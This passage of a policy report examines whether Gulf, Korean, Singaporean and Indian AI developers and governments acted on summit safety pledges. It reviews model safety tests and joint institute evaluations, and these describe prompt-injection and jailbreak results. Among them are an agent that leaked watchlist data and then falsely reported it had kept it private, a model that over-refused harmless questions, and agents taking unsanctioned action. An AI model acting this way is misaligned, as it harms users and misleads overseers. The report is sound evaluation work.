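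The theory explains the chip deals better than the signatures. A state that wants good relations with both the United States and China will readily endorse the Bletchley text, which both supported. Signing in Paris was slightly harder, but the UAE suffered no visible consequences in Washington for siding with the French hosts and China. The Americans evidently didn't treat the statement as a test of loyalty, so the UAE's signature is weak evidence of how it would have behaved in a real conflict between the two powers.

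A sceptic could go further and argue that both governments would have signed any text they were offered. The UAE's record lends this some support. It endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, a more detailed one in Seoul, a Paris statement that dropped the subject and an American declaration about supply chains. These texts differ considerably on what is important about AI, and there is no public sign that the UAE hesitated over any of them. If a government would sign any text its hosts proposed, its signature on one about catastrophic risk is no evidence that it fears such a risk.

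The objection applies less clearly to Saudi Arabia, whose absence from the Paris list is unexplained. A bigger problem with the objection is that neither country has ever faced a safety text that required it to give something up. The United States set such terms for chips, and G42 accepted them within months, including some that no contract required. Nobody has offered the Gulf states a similar deal in which licences depend on testing a model before release, so we don't know whether they would accept one.

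## Open-weight releases before and after the pledges

None of the published chip terms required a Gulf company to test a model before releasing it, so the developer decided whether to test. That decision matters most for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer alone chooses when to release such a model and, as with TII's Falcon models, cannot recall it afterwards. Developers normally also publish a technical report and a licence, which outsiders can compare with what the developer promised.

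If the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 changed how signatories release models, their later releases should come with safety tests that earlier ones lacked, and other developers should have improved their testing less. The evidence is incomplete, but it does not show this pattern. The clearest growth in safety testing came at an Abu Dhabi university that never signed the commitments, and its tests leave out biological and chemical weapons, a central concern at the Seoul summit where the commitments were announced.

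### Why these countries give models away

Many of these developers focus on a language that foreign models handle poorly or at greater expense. The Korean start-up Upstage calculates in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that foreign models need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as its own model for the same Korean text, so they cost more to run. Singapore's SEA-LION models serve Southeast Asian languages, while Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and the UAE's Jais focus on Arabic.

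Governments and companies also want models that no foreign supplier can withdraw. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and, seven months later, its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) both give reducing reliance on foreign proprietary systems as an aim. Open weights help because users can keep a copy. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, notes that researchers can rerun an open model such as LG's K-EXAONE indefinitely, whereas the provider can change a hosted model. This independence is only partial. SK Telecom planned to train A.X K2 for 70 days on 512 Nvidia chips, and the largest part of the model's English web text came from a collection assembled by Nvidia.

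In Abu Dhabi, reputation seems to matter more. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and G42 launched the reasoning model K2 Think in September 2025. In their statement, MBZUAI and G42 (2025) said that open innovation and public-private partnerships could "position Abu Dhabi as a global leader in AI". The statement covers the model's rankings, speed and openness but not its safety testing.

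Korea's government cares a great deal about adoption. In August 2026 it dropped the start-up Motif from its sovereign AI programme, in which A.X K1 had competed, even though Motif had the best score on an international benchmark. The vice minister responsible, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif's model was rated lower than its rivals for usability, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*.

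If a developer withheld a model under the pledge, speakers of its language would wait longer for one, its users would stay with foreign suppliers, and a rival would get the attention.

### What the documents record

The table covers the same questions for each release. "Not established" means that none of the works cited for that release settles the question, not that the answer is "no". LG, SK Telecom and KT joined only Korea's Business Pledge, so they are counted here as not having made the Frontier pledge.

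| Release | Developer made the Frontier pledge? | Test for biological, cyber or autonomy risk | Outside tester | Staged release | Use restrictions in the licence | Safety contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, 40B and 180B (TII, 2023) | Later | Not established | Not established | Not established | Permissive; details not established | Not established |
| Falcon2-11B (TII, May 2024) | Days later | Not established | Not established | Not established | Acceptable use policy | Not established |
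| K2 Think (MBZUAI with G42, September 2025) | G42 only | Refusal of cyberattack requests | None reported | No | Not established | Not established |
| K2-Horizon (MBZUAI, September 2026) | No | Refusal of cyberattack requests and misuse as an agent; weapons out of scope | None reported | No | None | Authors' addresses only |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage, July 2026) | No | None among its benchmarks | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
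| A.X K2 (SK Telecom, 2026) | No | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| K-EXAONE (LG) | No | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Mi:dm 2.0 (KT) | No | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Falcon since 2024 (TII), HyperCLOVA X SEED (Naver), Jais (G42 and MBZUAI) | TII, Naver and G42 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
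| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia), SEA-LION (Singapore) | No | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The gaps are worst for TII and Naver, the signatories whose open models would make the best comparison. Their publications under the pledge do not fill these gaps.

The only clear use restriction predates the pledge. TII released Falcon2-11B about a week before the Seoul summit, and its *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) describes a permissive licence with an acceptable use policy. Such a policy gives TII grounds for a legal complaint against someone who misuses the model, but it cannot prevent the misuse. MBZUAI's K2-Horizon, released more than two years later, has a standard Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict use.

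Falcon-180B, the TII model best suited to the pledge's tests, was also published months before the pledge existed. TII's own paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), called it "one of the three best language models in the world", alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. If that was right, Falcon-180B would have counted as a frontier model under the pledge.

### From K2 Think to K2-Horizon

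K2 Think is the best-documented release involving a signatory after the pledge. The university developed it and launched it jointly with G42, seven months after G42 published its own safety framework. *K2-Think* (2025) reports safety tests that used 100 prompts from each of 23 public benchmarks and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer. The model scored 0.75 overall. It averaged 0.83 on refusing high-risk requests and 0.72 on resisting jailbreaks, but scored 0.47 on requests for help with cyberattacks.

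The team openly acknowledged these weaknesses and released the model anyway. It said it was working to improve the "public facing deployment", meaning the version it hosts. Those improvements won't change copies that people have already downloaded.

G42's framework allows open release at its lowest security level, so by its terms, releasing K2 Think implied that the model was well below the biological and cyber thresholds. None of the 23 benchmarks could show this, because they measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, while the thresholds concern what it could do if it complied. G42 may have thought the framework didn't cover the university's model.

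The next generation came with far more testing. On 3 September 2026, the university released six K2-Horizon models, the largest with 375 billion parameters (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). Cornelißen noted the next day in *K2 Horizon* (2026) that the promised training data were still missing, but the university has since published them.

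The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026) by the university's K2 Team, followed in November. For the chat tests, the team scored 16,458 answers from each model, about seven times as many as for K2 Think. The largest model scored 0.976 on refusing plainly harmful requests. It scored 0.76 on cyberattack assistance, up from K2 Think's 0.47, but the comparison is rough because the team used different samples.

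K2-V2, the university's model from December 2025, refused too many harmless requests. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model scored only 0.11 on one set of innocent questions worded to look dangerous. K2-Horizon is much better at answering such questions, but its score for resisting jailbreaks is 0.918, down from K2-V2's 0.967. Both models have an overall average of 0.901.

K2-Horizon did much worse as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser or file system. The team gave it 254 malicious tasks and counted how often it provided no usable help.

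| Model | Malicious tasks with no usable help |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 71.6% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 58.7% |
| K2-Horizon, largest model (MBZUAI) | 58.3% |

In 40 of these tasks, the user's request was harmless, but a web page or file contained hostile instructions. K2-Horizon fully refused in one case and gave the attacker usable help in 25. The team ran each task once, and no attacker adapted to the model's answers, so the real figures could be worse.

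Of these four developers, only Zhipu has made the Frontier pledge, and its model did best. One company is too few to show that signing improves behaviour, and Zhipu had published no safety framework by late 2025.

The K2 Team concluded that its results do not support "unattended or broad-authority agentic use" at any model size. A developer could enforce this limit on a hosted model by switching off certain tools, but can only advise users to follow it when the model is released with open weights under an Apache licence.

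The team wrote four new benchmarks about the UAE, including one on harmful requests involving royal-family members, government bodies and critical infrastructure. The largest model refused 99.5 percent of those requests. The team excluded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its testing, along with deception and "other frontier risks". So it built new tests for risks it cared about, but these were mostly not the risks that the Seoul pledge was designed for.

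Refusal scores are also less reassuring for an open model than for a hosted one, because users can retrain the weights until the model stops refusing. K2-V2's developers acknowledged that sufficiently hostile prompts could get past even their strongest versions. K2-Horizon's users may not need to retrain the model, because the release includes 380 checkpoints (copies saved throughout training), many from before the stage in which models usually learn to refuse.

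### Korea's sovereign AI programme

The Korean government supplies its developers with chips and decides who stays in the programme, which gives it more influence over them than any summit text does. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif led the four teams that competed in the second round, and none of these companies had made the Frontier pledge.

The scoring gave safety very little weight. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, outside experts for 35 and users for 25. Safety was one of seven fields in a Korean benchmark worth 15 points. If the fields counted equally, safety was worth about two of the 100 points. The teams scored almost the same on that benchmark, with an average of 13.05 and a top score of 13.4, so it can hardly have affected which teams advanced.

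The three remaining teams are under pressure to build bigger models. *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (안, 2026) reported that the government would give them more of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips and was planning new support for a top-tier model. LG wants to turn K-EXAONE into a frontier-class model, and its research co-head Lim Woo-hyung called a large increase in size unavoidable (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). The government will choose the final two teams in early 2027 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*). It could still make a test for dangerous capabilities a condition of the last round, which would cost little compared with the chips.

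The developers do consider safety, but mostly in the sense of whether a model's answers are acceptable. Upstage compared Solar Open 2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash over 835 turns of Korean conversation and found that safety was among Solar Open 2's biggest advantages. It attributed this partly to knowing which requests count as harmful under Korean norms. SK Telecom included safety among the goals of A.X K2's final training. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes how KT, another large telecommunications company, tested its model for harmful content, legal problems and social or economic misuse. This work is useful for a company that wants to sell a chatbot, but it does not show whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

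### Tests by outsiders

Open weights do have one safety advantage in that anyone can test the model without asking the developer. KT effectively tested another Korean company's model when it used LG's EXAONE 3.5 as a baseline in its own safety tests.

*SafeRBench* (2025), an academic study, compared 19 reasoning models on ten measures of how well they recognise danger and how much risk their answers create. LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE scored 39.54 for overall safety, where higher is safer, and its 7.8-billion-parameter version scored 35.34. Both did only slightly better than a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which scored 33.75.

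EXAONE looked better in Korean. *AssurAI* (2025) used a Korean dataset covering 35 categories of risk and gave EXAONE 3.5 an average safety score of 3.90, on a different scale. The model did particularly well on hate speech, harm to children and privacy. The studies tested different EXAONE models with different questions, so their results do not contradict each other, but a developer could honestly quote either one.

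Outside tests of this kind usually come after the release, when the developer can no longer withhold the model. Users can still learn about risks from the results, and the developer can use them to improve its next model.

### Whether the models are too weak to matter

Developers in middle powers can reasonably respond that the pledge covers only frontier models, and that most of their models fall short of the frontier. Their training compute supports this. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to A.X K1, pre-training took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the largest K2-Horizon model, 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> for A.X K2 and 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Solar Open 2. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model used the most compute of that family, about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, because it uses all its parameters on every token. All of these figures are less than a twentieth of the threshold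 in Korean law.

Developers can now train much more capable models with the same compute. Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2023. Solar Open 2 took less than a third of that and scored 86.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In the 2025 K2 Think comparison, the highest score on the same test was 86.0 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-5. Small differences between two teams' measurements mean little, and multiple-choice questions don't test laboratory skills. Still, a model well behind the frontier can answer science questions about as well as the leading models did a year earlier.

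METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers in this position. Under it, a developer may skip the more demanding tests as long as its model scores below chosen limits on simpler ones. In the template's example, the limits are set below the scores of the best models of early 2024. The seven-billion-parameter K2-Horizon, which can run on a laptop, would probably fail that condition. It scored 95.2 percent on the programming test HumanEval with a decoding add-on that leaves its answers essentially unchanged, while METR's reference score for GPT-4o from May 2024 is 91.0. MBZUAI never agreed to follow the template, but being behind the frontier is no longer enough for a developer to meet it.

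A better version of the defence is that withholding one of these models would achieve little, because someone who wanted to misuse an open model could use Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 instead. This argument is strong if the alternatives are more dangerous, but a developer has to test whether they are. Benchmarks of mathematics or Korean office work do not measure which model would be more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen.

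Full tests of that question take substantial resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the main methods as automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and trials that compare what people can do with and without the model. One such study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), needed 527 non-experts to write attack plans and 67 experts to grade them. It would be unreasonable to expect a university to repeat this for six models.

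Automated tests take much less work. The same taxonomy describes a 322-question test of practical virology knowledge. The K2 Team already scored 16,458 answers per model, so adding those questions would have increased its chat testing by about 2 percent.

A developer that had checked whether its model was too weak to pose a serious risk could show quite easily that it had done so. It would set a limit in advance and publish the model's scores on a few biological and cyber benchmarks with the release, alongside those of experts and existing open models. It would also need to test a version retrained to comply with harmful requests, since an attacker could make one. METR's template adds a consultation with an outside auditor every three to six months. A statement that the model scored far below the limit would then be evidence of the check, even if the release did not change.

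Reflection, an American company that did not make the Seoul pledge, has published something close to this. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the security company Irregular's tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Beam succeeded in 43 to 60 percent of individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the full attack scenarios, and Irregular concluded that it did not materially change the threat. Reflection also paid two outside firms for 1,500 hours of red-teaming, which covered biological and chemical weapons.

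## Singapore: a testing institute and the joint tests it helped to run

Reflection could hire outside testers because it had the money and wanted the result. Singapore's government has spent several years trying to make outside testing routine. It publishes free testing software with guidance on using it, funds research, and introduces companies to commercial AI testers. Singapore has no general AI law like Korea's, so companies are not fined for ignoring the guidance.

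Singapore's institute has examined real models and published its findings, which puts it at level 3 on the five-level scale. It is harder to show that any developer changed a model, a safeguard or a release as a result.

### A centre that already existed

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, sets the institute's policy and deals with its foreign partners. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the centre runs on a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars that began on 1 October 2022, thirteen months before the Bletchley summit.

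The grant pays for work on data sharing and other kinds of digital trust as well as AI safety. Because of it, Singapore already had a funded centre that could become an AI safety institute when its leaders endorsed such institutes in Seoul. This looks like screening, since Singapore was willing and able before it signed. Korea, by contrast, opened its institute six months after the summit, with borrowed staff.

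The institute mainly studies AI agents and how models behave in different languages. It also studies AI's effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Its published remit gives it no power to demand a model from a developer or stop a release.

Its software comes from a wider programme called AI Verify. The original toolkit, from 2022, checks conventional machine-learning systems for qualities such as fairness and robustness. A later tool, Moonshot, which anyone can download, runs sets of test questions on language models and records the answers. IMDA also offers a Starter Kit for companies that build applications on language models, with voluntary guidelines on four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack.

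Singapore has also tried to shape what researchers work on. Researchers from several countries drew up the 2025 Singapore Consensus after a meeting there. It lists urgent problems in assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition covers the growth of misuse and incidents, and has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In January 2026, IMDA published guidance on agents, which advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data and to decide in advance which actions need human approval. Both the research agenda and the guidance are level 2, because neither is binding.

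### Business, rules and the two powers

Singaporean officials are most open about the business reason. One of the Digital Trust Centre's stated objectives is to strengthen the country's status as "a trusted hub in the digital economy". In February 2025 the digital ministry said that a new testing pilot would shape future standards and enlarge the market for independent AI testing at home and abroad, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. In May 2026 the minister, Josephine Teo, announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, which could help them sell their services to foreign clients. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes the scheme as the first of its kind in Asia.

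A small state also has an interest in shared rules, because its market is too small to make foreign developers follow its own. Singapore acted consistently with that interest when it co-led the testing work of the international network of institutes, wrote the instructions that other countries' annotators followed, and ran much of the testing on Moonshot. The network's first guide for evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), refers readers to both Moonshot and the Starter Kit. The ministry stated the commercial aim outright, but the interest in shared rules is inferred from what Singapore did.

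The evidence that Singapore wants to be a bridge between the United States and China is weaker. The network includes the United States but not China. Singapore's own testing contest in 2026 was broader, with participants from 14 countries looking for data leaks in AI applications. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) acknowledges partner institutes including Concordia AI, from China, and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of Singapore as a bridge, but only among researchers, because Concordia AI does not represent the Chinese government.

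The business reason is probably the main one, because it explains choices that go beyond the summit texts, such as accrediting testers. Singapore could have business reasons and still be concerned about risk. It kept testing after the Paris summit had moved on to other subjects, which a government interested only in summits would have had little reason to do. It is mostly concerned about everyday failures, such as an AI customer-service agent that gives away private data, and less about weapons or loss of control.

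### The Network and its missing members

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. In the Network's *Mission statement* (2024), they said they were building on the Seoul Statement of Intent. The Network is therefore one of the few summit promises that governments have kept.

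In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The British and American institutes had dropped the word from their own names earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents better measurement as a way to build public trust and so get more people using AI. Two months later NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

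The members' daily work changed less than the name did. From the start, they had described their joint tests as exercises in testing methods and avoided drawing conclusions about particular models.

India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not founding members of the Network, and none had joined by its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. They had probably not been offered the Statement of Intent, so their absence partly reflects that earlier choice of countries. But Kenya joined without having endorsed the Statement. India's absence is odd, since the members planned to meet at its summit in February 2026.

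### Four joint tests

The Network has published three joint tests. Singapore and Korea ran another together, and its results came out in 2026. In most of these tests, a "judge" model (a language model instructed to grade) marked the answers, and people then checked its marks.

| Test | Who ran it | Models | Languages | Material | Disagreement between people and judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
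| Pilot (2024) | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one benchmark | Three public benchmarks | No human grading reported |
| Multilingual safeguards (2025) | Nine members, led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts | Up to 18.9%, depending on language |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks (2025) | Nine members, led by Singapore | Two, unnamed | 9 | 156 tasks per language | 15 to 41%, depending on language and judge |
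| Agents: cybersecurity (2025) | UK, EU and Australia, led by the UK | Two open models, unnamed | Not a language test | 119 tasks, usually 10 attempts each | No overall comparison |
| Agents: data leaks (2026) | Singapore and Korea | Three, unnamed | Not a language test | 12 tasks, 720 runs | 0.7% and 4.4% of criteria |

The two agent strands of 2025 formed a single exercise. The United States helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the later tests.

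In the pilot, three teams gave Meta's Llama model the same set of primary-school arithmetic problems. Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9 percent, and the American team scored it at 96.4 percent. The teams then compared their code and transcripts, and Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) attributes the gap to differences in how much text they let the model write and how their software picked out the final answer. Once they corrected these differences, Singapore's score was 96.2 percent.

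Scores on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions ranged from 73.3 for the British team to 82.7 for the American one. These are F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer it gave. Debugging could not remove this gap, because the teams had chosen different approaches. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions. They also ran a general knowledge benchmark in 14 languages, where the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

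*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of model safeguards in ten languages, which the institutes first reported in 2025. The full set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Singapore ran the test in all ten languages, though some had only part of the set. Where a human annotator and the judge model disagreed, the human verdict counted.

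One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average, and the other 73.7 percent. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Surprisingly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

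The judge model's verdicts differed from the annotators' most often in Japanese (18.9 percent), Telugu (15.0 percent) and Mandarin (10.6 percent). In the most common type of disagreement, the judge model passed an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge model passed the answer as factual and cautious, but the human annotator failed it for helping with the test.

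Human graders also had difficulties. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired. A prompt meant to get the model to infringe copyright was therefore a request for something legal there.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the next joint exercise, also from 2025. Some tasks asked an agent to commit fraud or steal data. Others were harmless in themselves, but a file or web page contained a hidden hostile instruction. In a third group, the agent could go wrong through carelessness. One of these tasks asked it to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

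The larger model passed 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. In English, agents could not complete about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

A model could also seem safe because it was incompetent. The smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the data-leak tasks. The Canadian annotators concluded that it was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. This is probably the most useful finding for countries whose languages current models handle badly, since a reassuring score could get worse with the next model.

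Judge models did worse here than with the chat prompts. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually too lenient. When an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, they classed the request as harmless.

The British-led strand tested agents on cybersecurity puzzles, in which an agent has to break into a system or a file to find a hidden answer. Forty puzzles were at a professional level and 79 came from an easier set. The teams varied the instructions, the tools, the token budget and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The choice of puzzle set mattered more than any of these. Doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes.

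Higher temperature settings worsened Model E's performance but not Model F's. (The summary of findings mistakenly swaps the two.) The test machines also had faults, such as missing files. A keyword search found signs of these faults in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's, so the scores may understate what the agents could do.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. The agents had to welcome new employees, handle refunds, book flights and write public help pages without revealing passwords, customer details or internal notes. The institutes in Singapore and Korea each built their own version of the test and ran every task ten times with each of three agents.

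The agents met most of the criteria but seldom all. Between 17 and 58 percent of Singapore's runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent and the set of tasks, compared with 15 to 35 percent of Korea's. When a pushy customer asked about a late delivery in Singapore's runs, two of the agents did the job correctly every time but also broke at least one rule on data every time. Another agent, handling a refund, noted that it should not reveal that the customer was on a watchlist. It then sent the customer that information and reported that it had kept the information private.

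The judge model did much better than in 2025. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with it on 99.3 percent of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6 percent in Korea's. Baek and colleagues had replaced broad verdicts with narrow questions, such as whether an email contained a particular kind of password. Agreement on whole runs, which is the fairer comparison with the earlier tests, was 91.7 percent in Singapore's sample. The tasks and models were different, but this looks like real progress in method.

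### What developers did with the results

The published findings do not link any of these tests to a change in a model, a safeguard or a release. Vij and colleagues' main lessons for developers are that a warning at the start of an answer does not make the rest safe, and that they should train and test their models in every language the models officially support. The advice is sensible, but it was published without a reply from Google, which makes Gemma, or from Mistral.

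The design of the tests made a visible effect unlikely. The models were already in use, so no release decision was pending. In the multilingual test, the institutes named the two models, Gemma and Mistral, but reported their scores only as A and B. In the agent tests, they named no models. Customers therefore could not use the results to choose between Gemma and Mistral, and journalists could not ask either company about its score.

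There is some doubt about which Mistral model they tested. Vij and colleagues describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. This fits Gemma 2, but Mistral Large has 123 billion.

Developers may have received the detailed results privately and acted on them. Anonymity may also have made it easier for nine governments to publish together, since none had to criticise another member's company. But anonymity removes the reputational pressure that Simmons considered the main way a commitment constrains anyone. Publishing results by name would have mildly reminded Mistral that its safety framework was overdue.

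According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute has since recommended that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. This advice would have helped with the joint tests, which mostly informed decisions about how to design the next test.

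### Testing applications already in service

Singapore's other approach is to test the products that companies build on top of models. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. According to the foundation, more than 100 people took part, across ten industries.

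AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons for testing the application instead of the model. First, how much error is tolerable depends on the use, and a hospital can tolerate less than a shop can in its chatbot. Second, an application has more parts that can fail, because a company connects the model to its own data and systems, and benchmarks of the model won't catch errors such as reading from the wrong database.

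A test of this kind can change a product more directly than the joint tests can, because the organisation that volunteers an application can also fix it. However, the totals measure participation and do not show how many of the 17 organisations altered, delayed or withdrew an application, which is what level 5 would require.

The changes the organisers report are to Singapore's own programme. They used the pilot's lessons in the Starter Kit, planned to add them to the free testing software, and recruited another group of companies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. They also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing a test to interpreting its result. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* quotes one of those involved, Mr Shameek, as saying the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust".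 The disagreements between people and judge models in the joint tests support this conclusion, and are a practical reason for the planned market for accredited testers.

### Observing first, acting later

Schwab and colleagues make the broadest criticism of institutes like Singapore's. They find that when middle powers deal with models directly, these countries build the capacity to observe them but impose few duties on developers. Almost every evaluation body in their survey lacks the power to act on its findings, so it could not stop a developer from releasing a model it had found to be dangerous.

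Access is unequal within the Network too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the multilingual test as "extractive collaboration", because Singapore chose the platform, ran the models and led the analysis, while Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote them up. The label seems harsh, since anyone could download the models tested, and Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks, with their tools, to the next exercise. But Kenya did depend on Singapore, just as the middle powers depend on American developers, who set the terms on which they see any unreleased model.

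Singapore's defenders can reply that reliable testing methods have to come before enforcement powers, and the pilot supports them. If a law had banned any model scoring below 95 percent on those arithmetic problems, Llama would at first have failed in Singapore and passed in the United States because of a difference in software settings. Results also differed on harder tests. On the tasks that Singapore designed for the 2026 study, the best agent was fully correct and safe in 58 percent of Singapore's runs and 35 percent of Korea's, although the two institutes had agreed on the tasks and the criteria. A developer penalized on the basis of either figure would have a good case for challenging the penalty in court.

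The members also had to work to agree on the basics. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that by February 2026 they had agreed that evaluators should state their purpose, report their uncertainty and consider different languages. They had not agreed on whether a test needs an explanation of how what it measures could lead to harm.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the Network's pace and choice of subject. The Network's July 2026 guide covers automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. An institute would need those methods to test for the severe risks that ministers named in Seoul. The members say they will turn to agents next, but agents are already in use. Schwab and colleagues report that by July 2026 the British institute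 had recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

A government can improve its testing methods and its access to models independently. It could require a developer to provide a model for testing without attaching any penalty to the score, and its institute would learn more from an unreleased model than from one that has been public for months. Singapore could make some progress without a law by naming the models it tests, sending each developer the results before publication, and publishing the developer's reply.

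## India: hosting the 2026 summit and changing its subject

India helped move the summits away from severe risk, first as co-chair in Paris and then as host of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety", and more countries endorsed it than any earlier summit text.

### From safety to impact

The summits' names show the change. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, counted how often each declaration refers to AI safety. The last column below follows the official lists.

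| Declaration | References to AI safety | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul (leaders), 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

India organised its summit around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. One group, on "Safe and Trusted AI", proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of testing tools for developing countries. The summit's declaration changed the group's subject to "Secure and Trusted AI" and apparently renamed the collection the "Trusted AI Commons". Nobody has publicly explained the new wording, but the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names the year before.

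### What India wanted from hosting

India was the first developing country to host one of these summits, and its ministers stressed this. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision of AI "has been accepted by the world", according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. He also said the company commitments put India "at the forefront" of a view of AI governance led by developing countries, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

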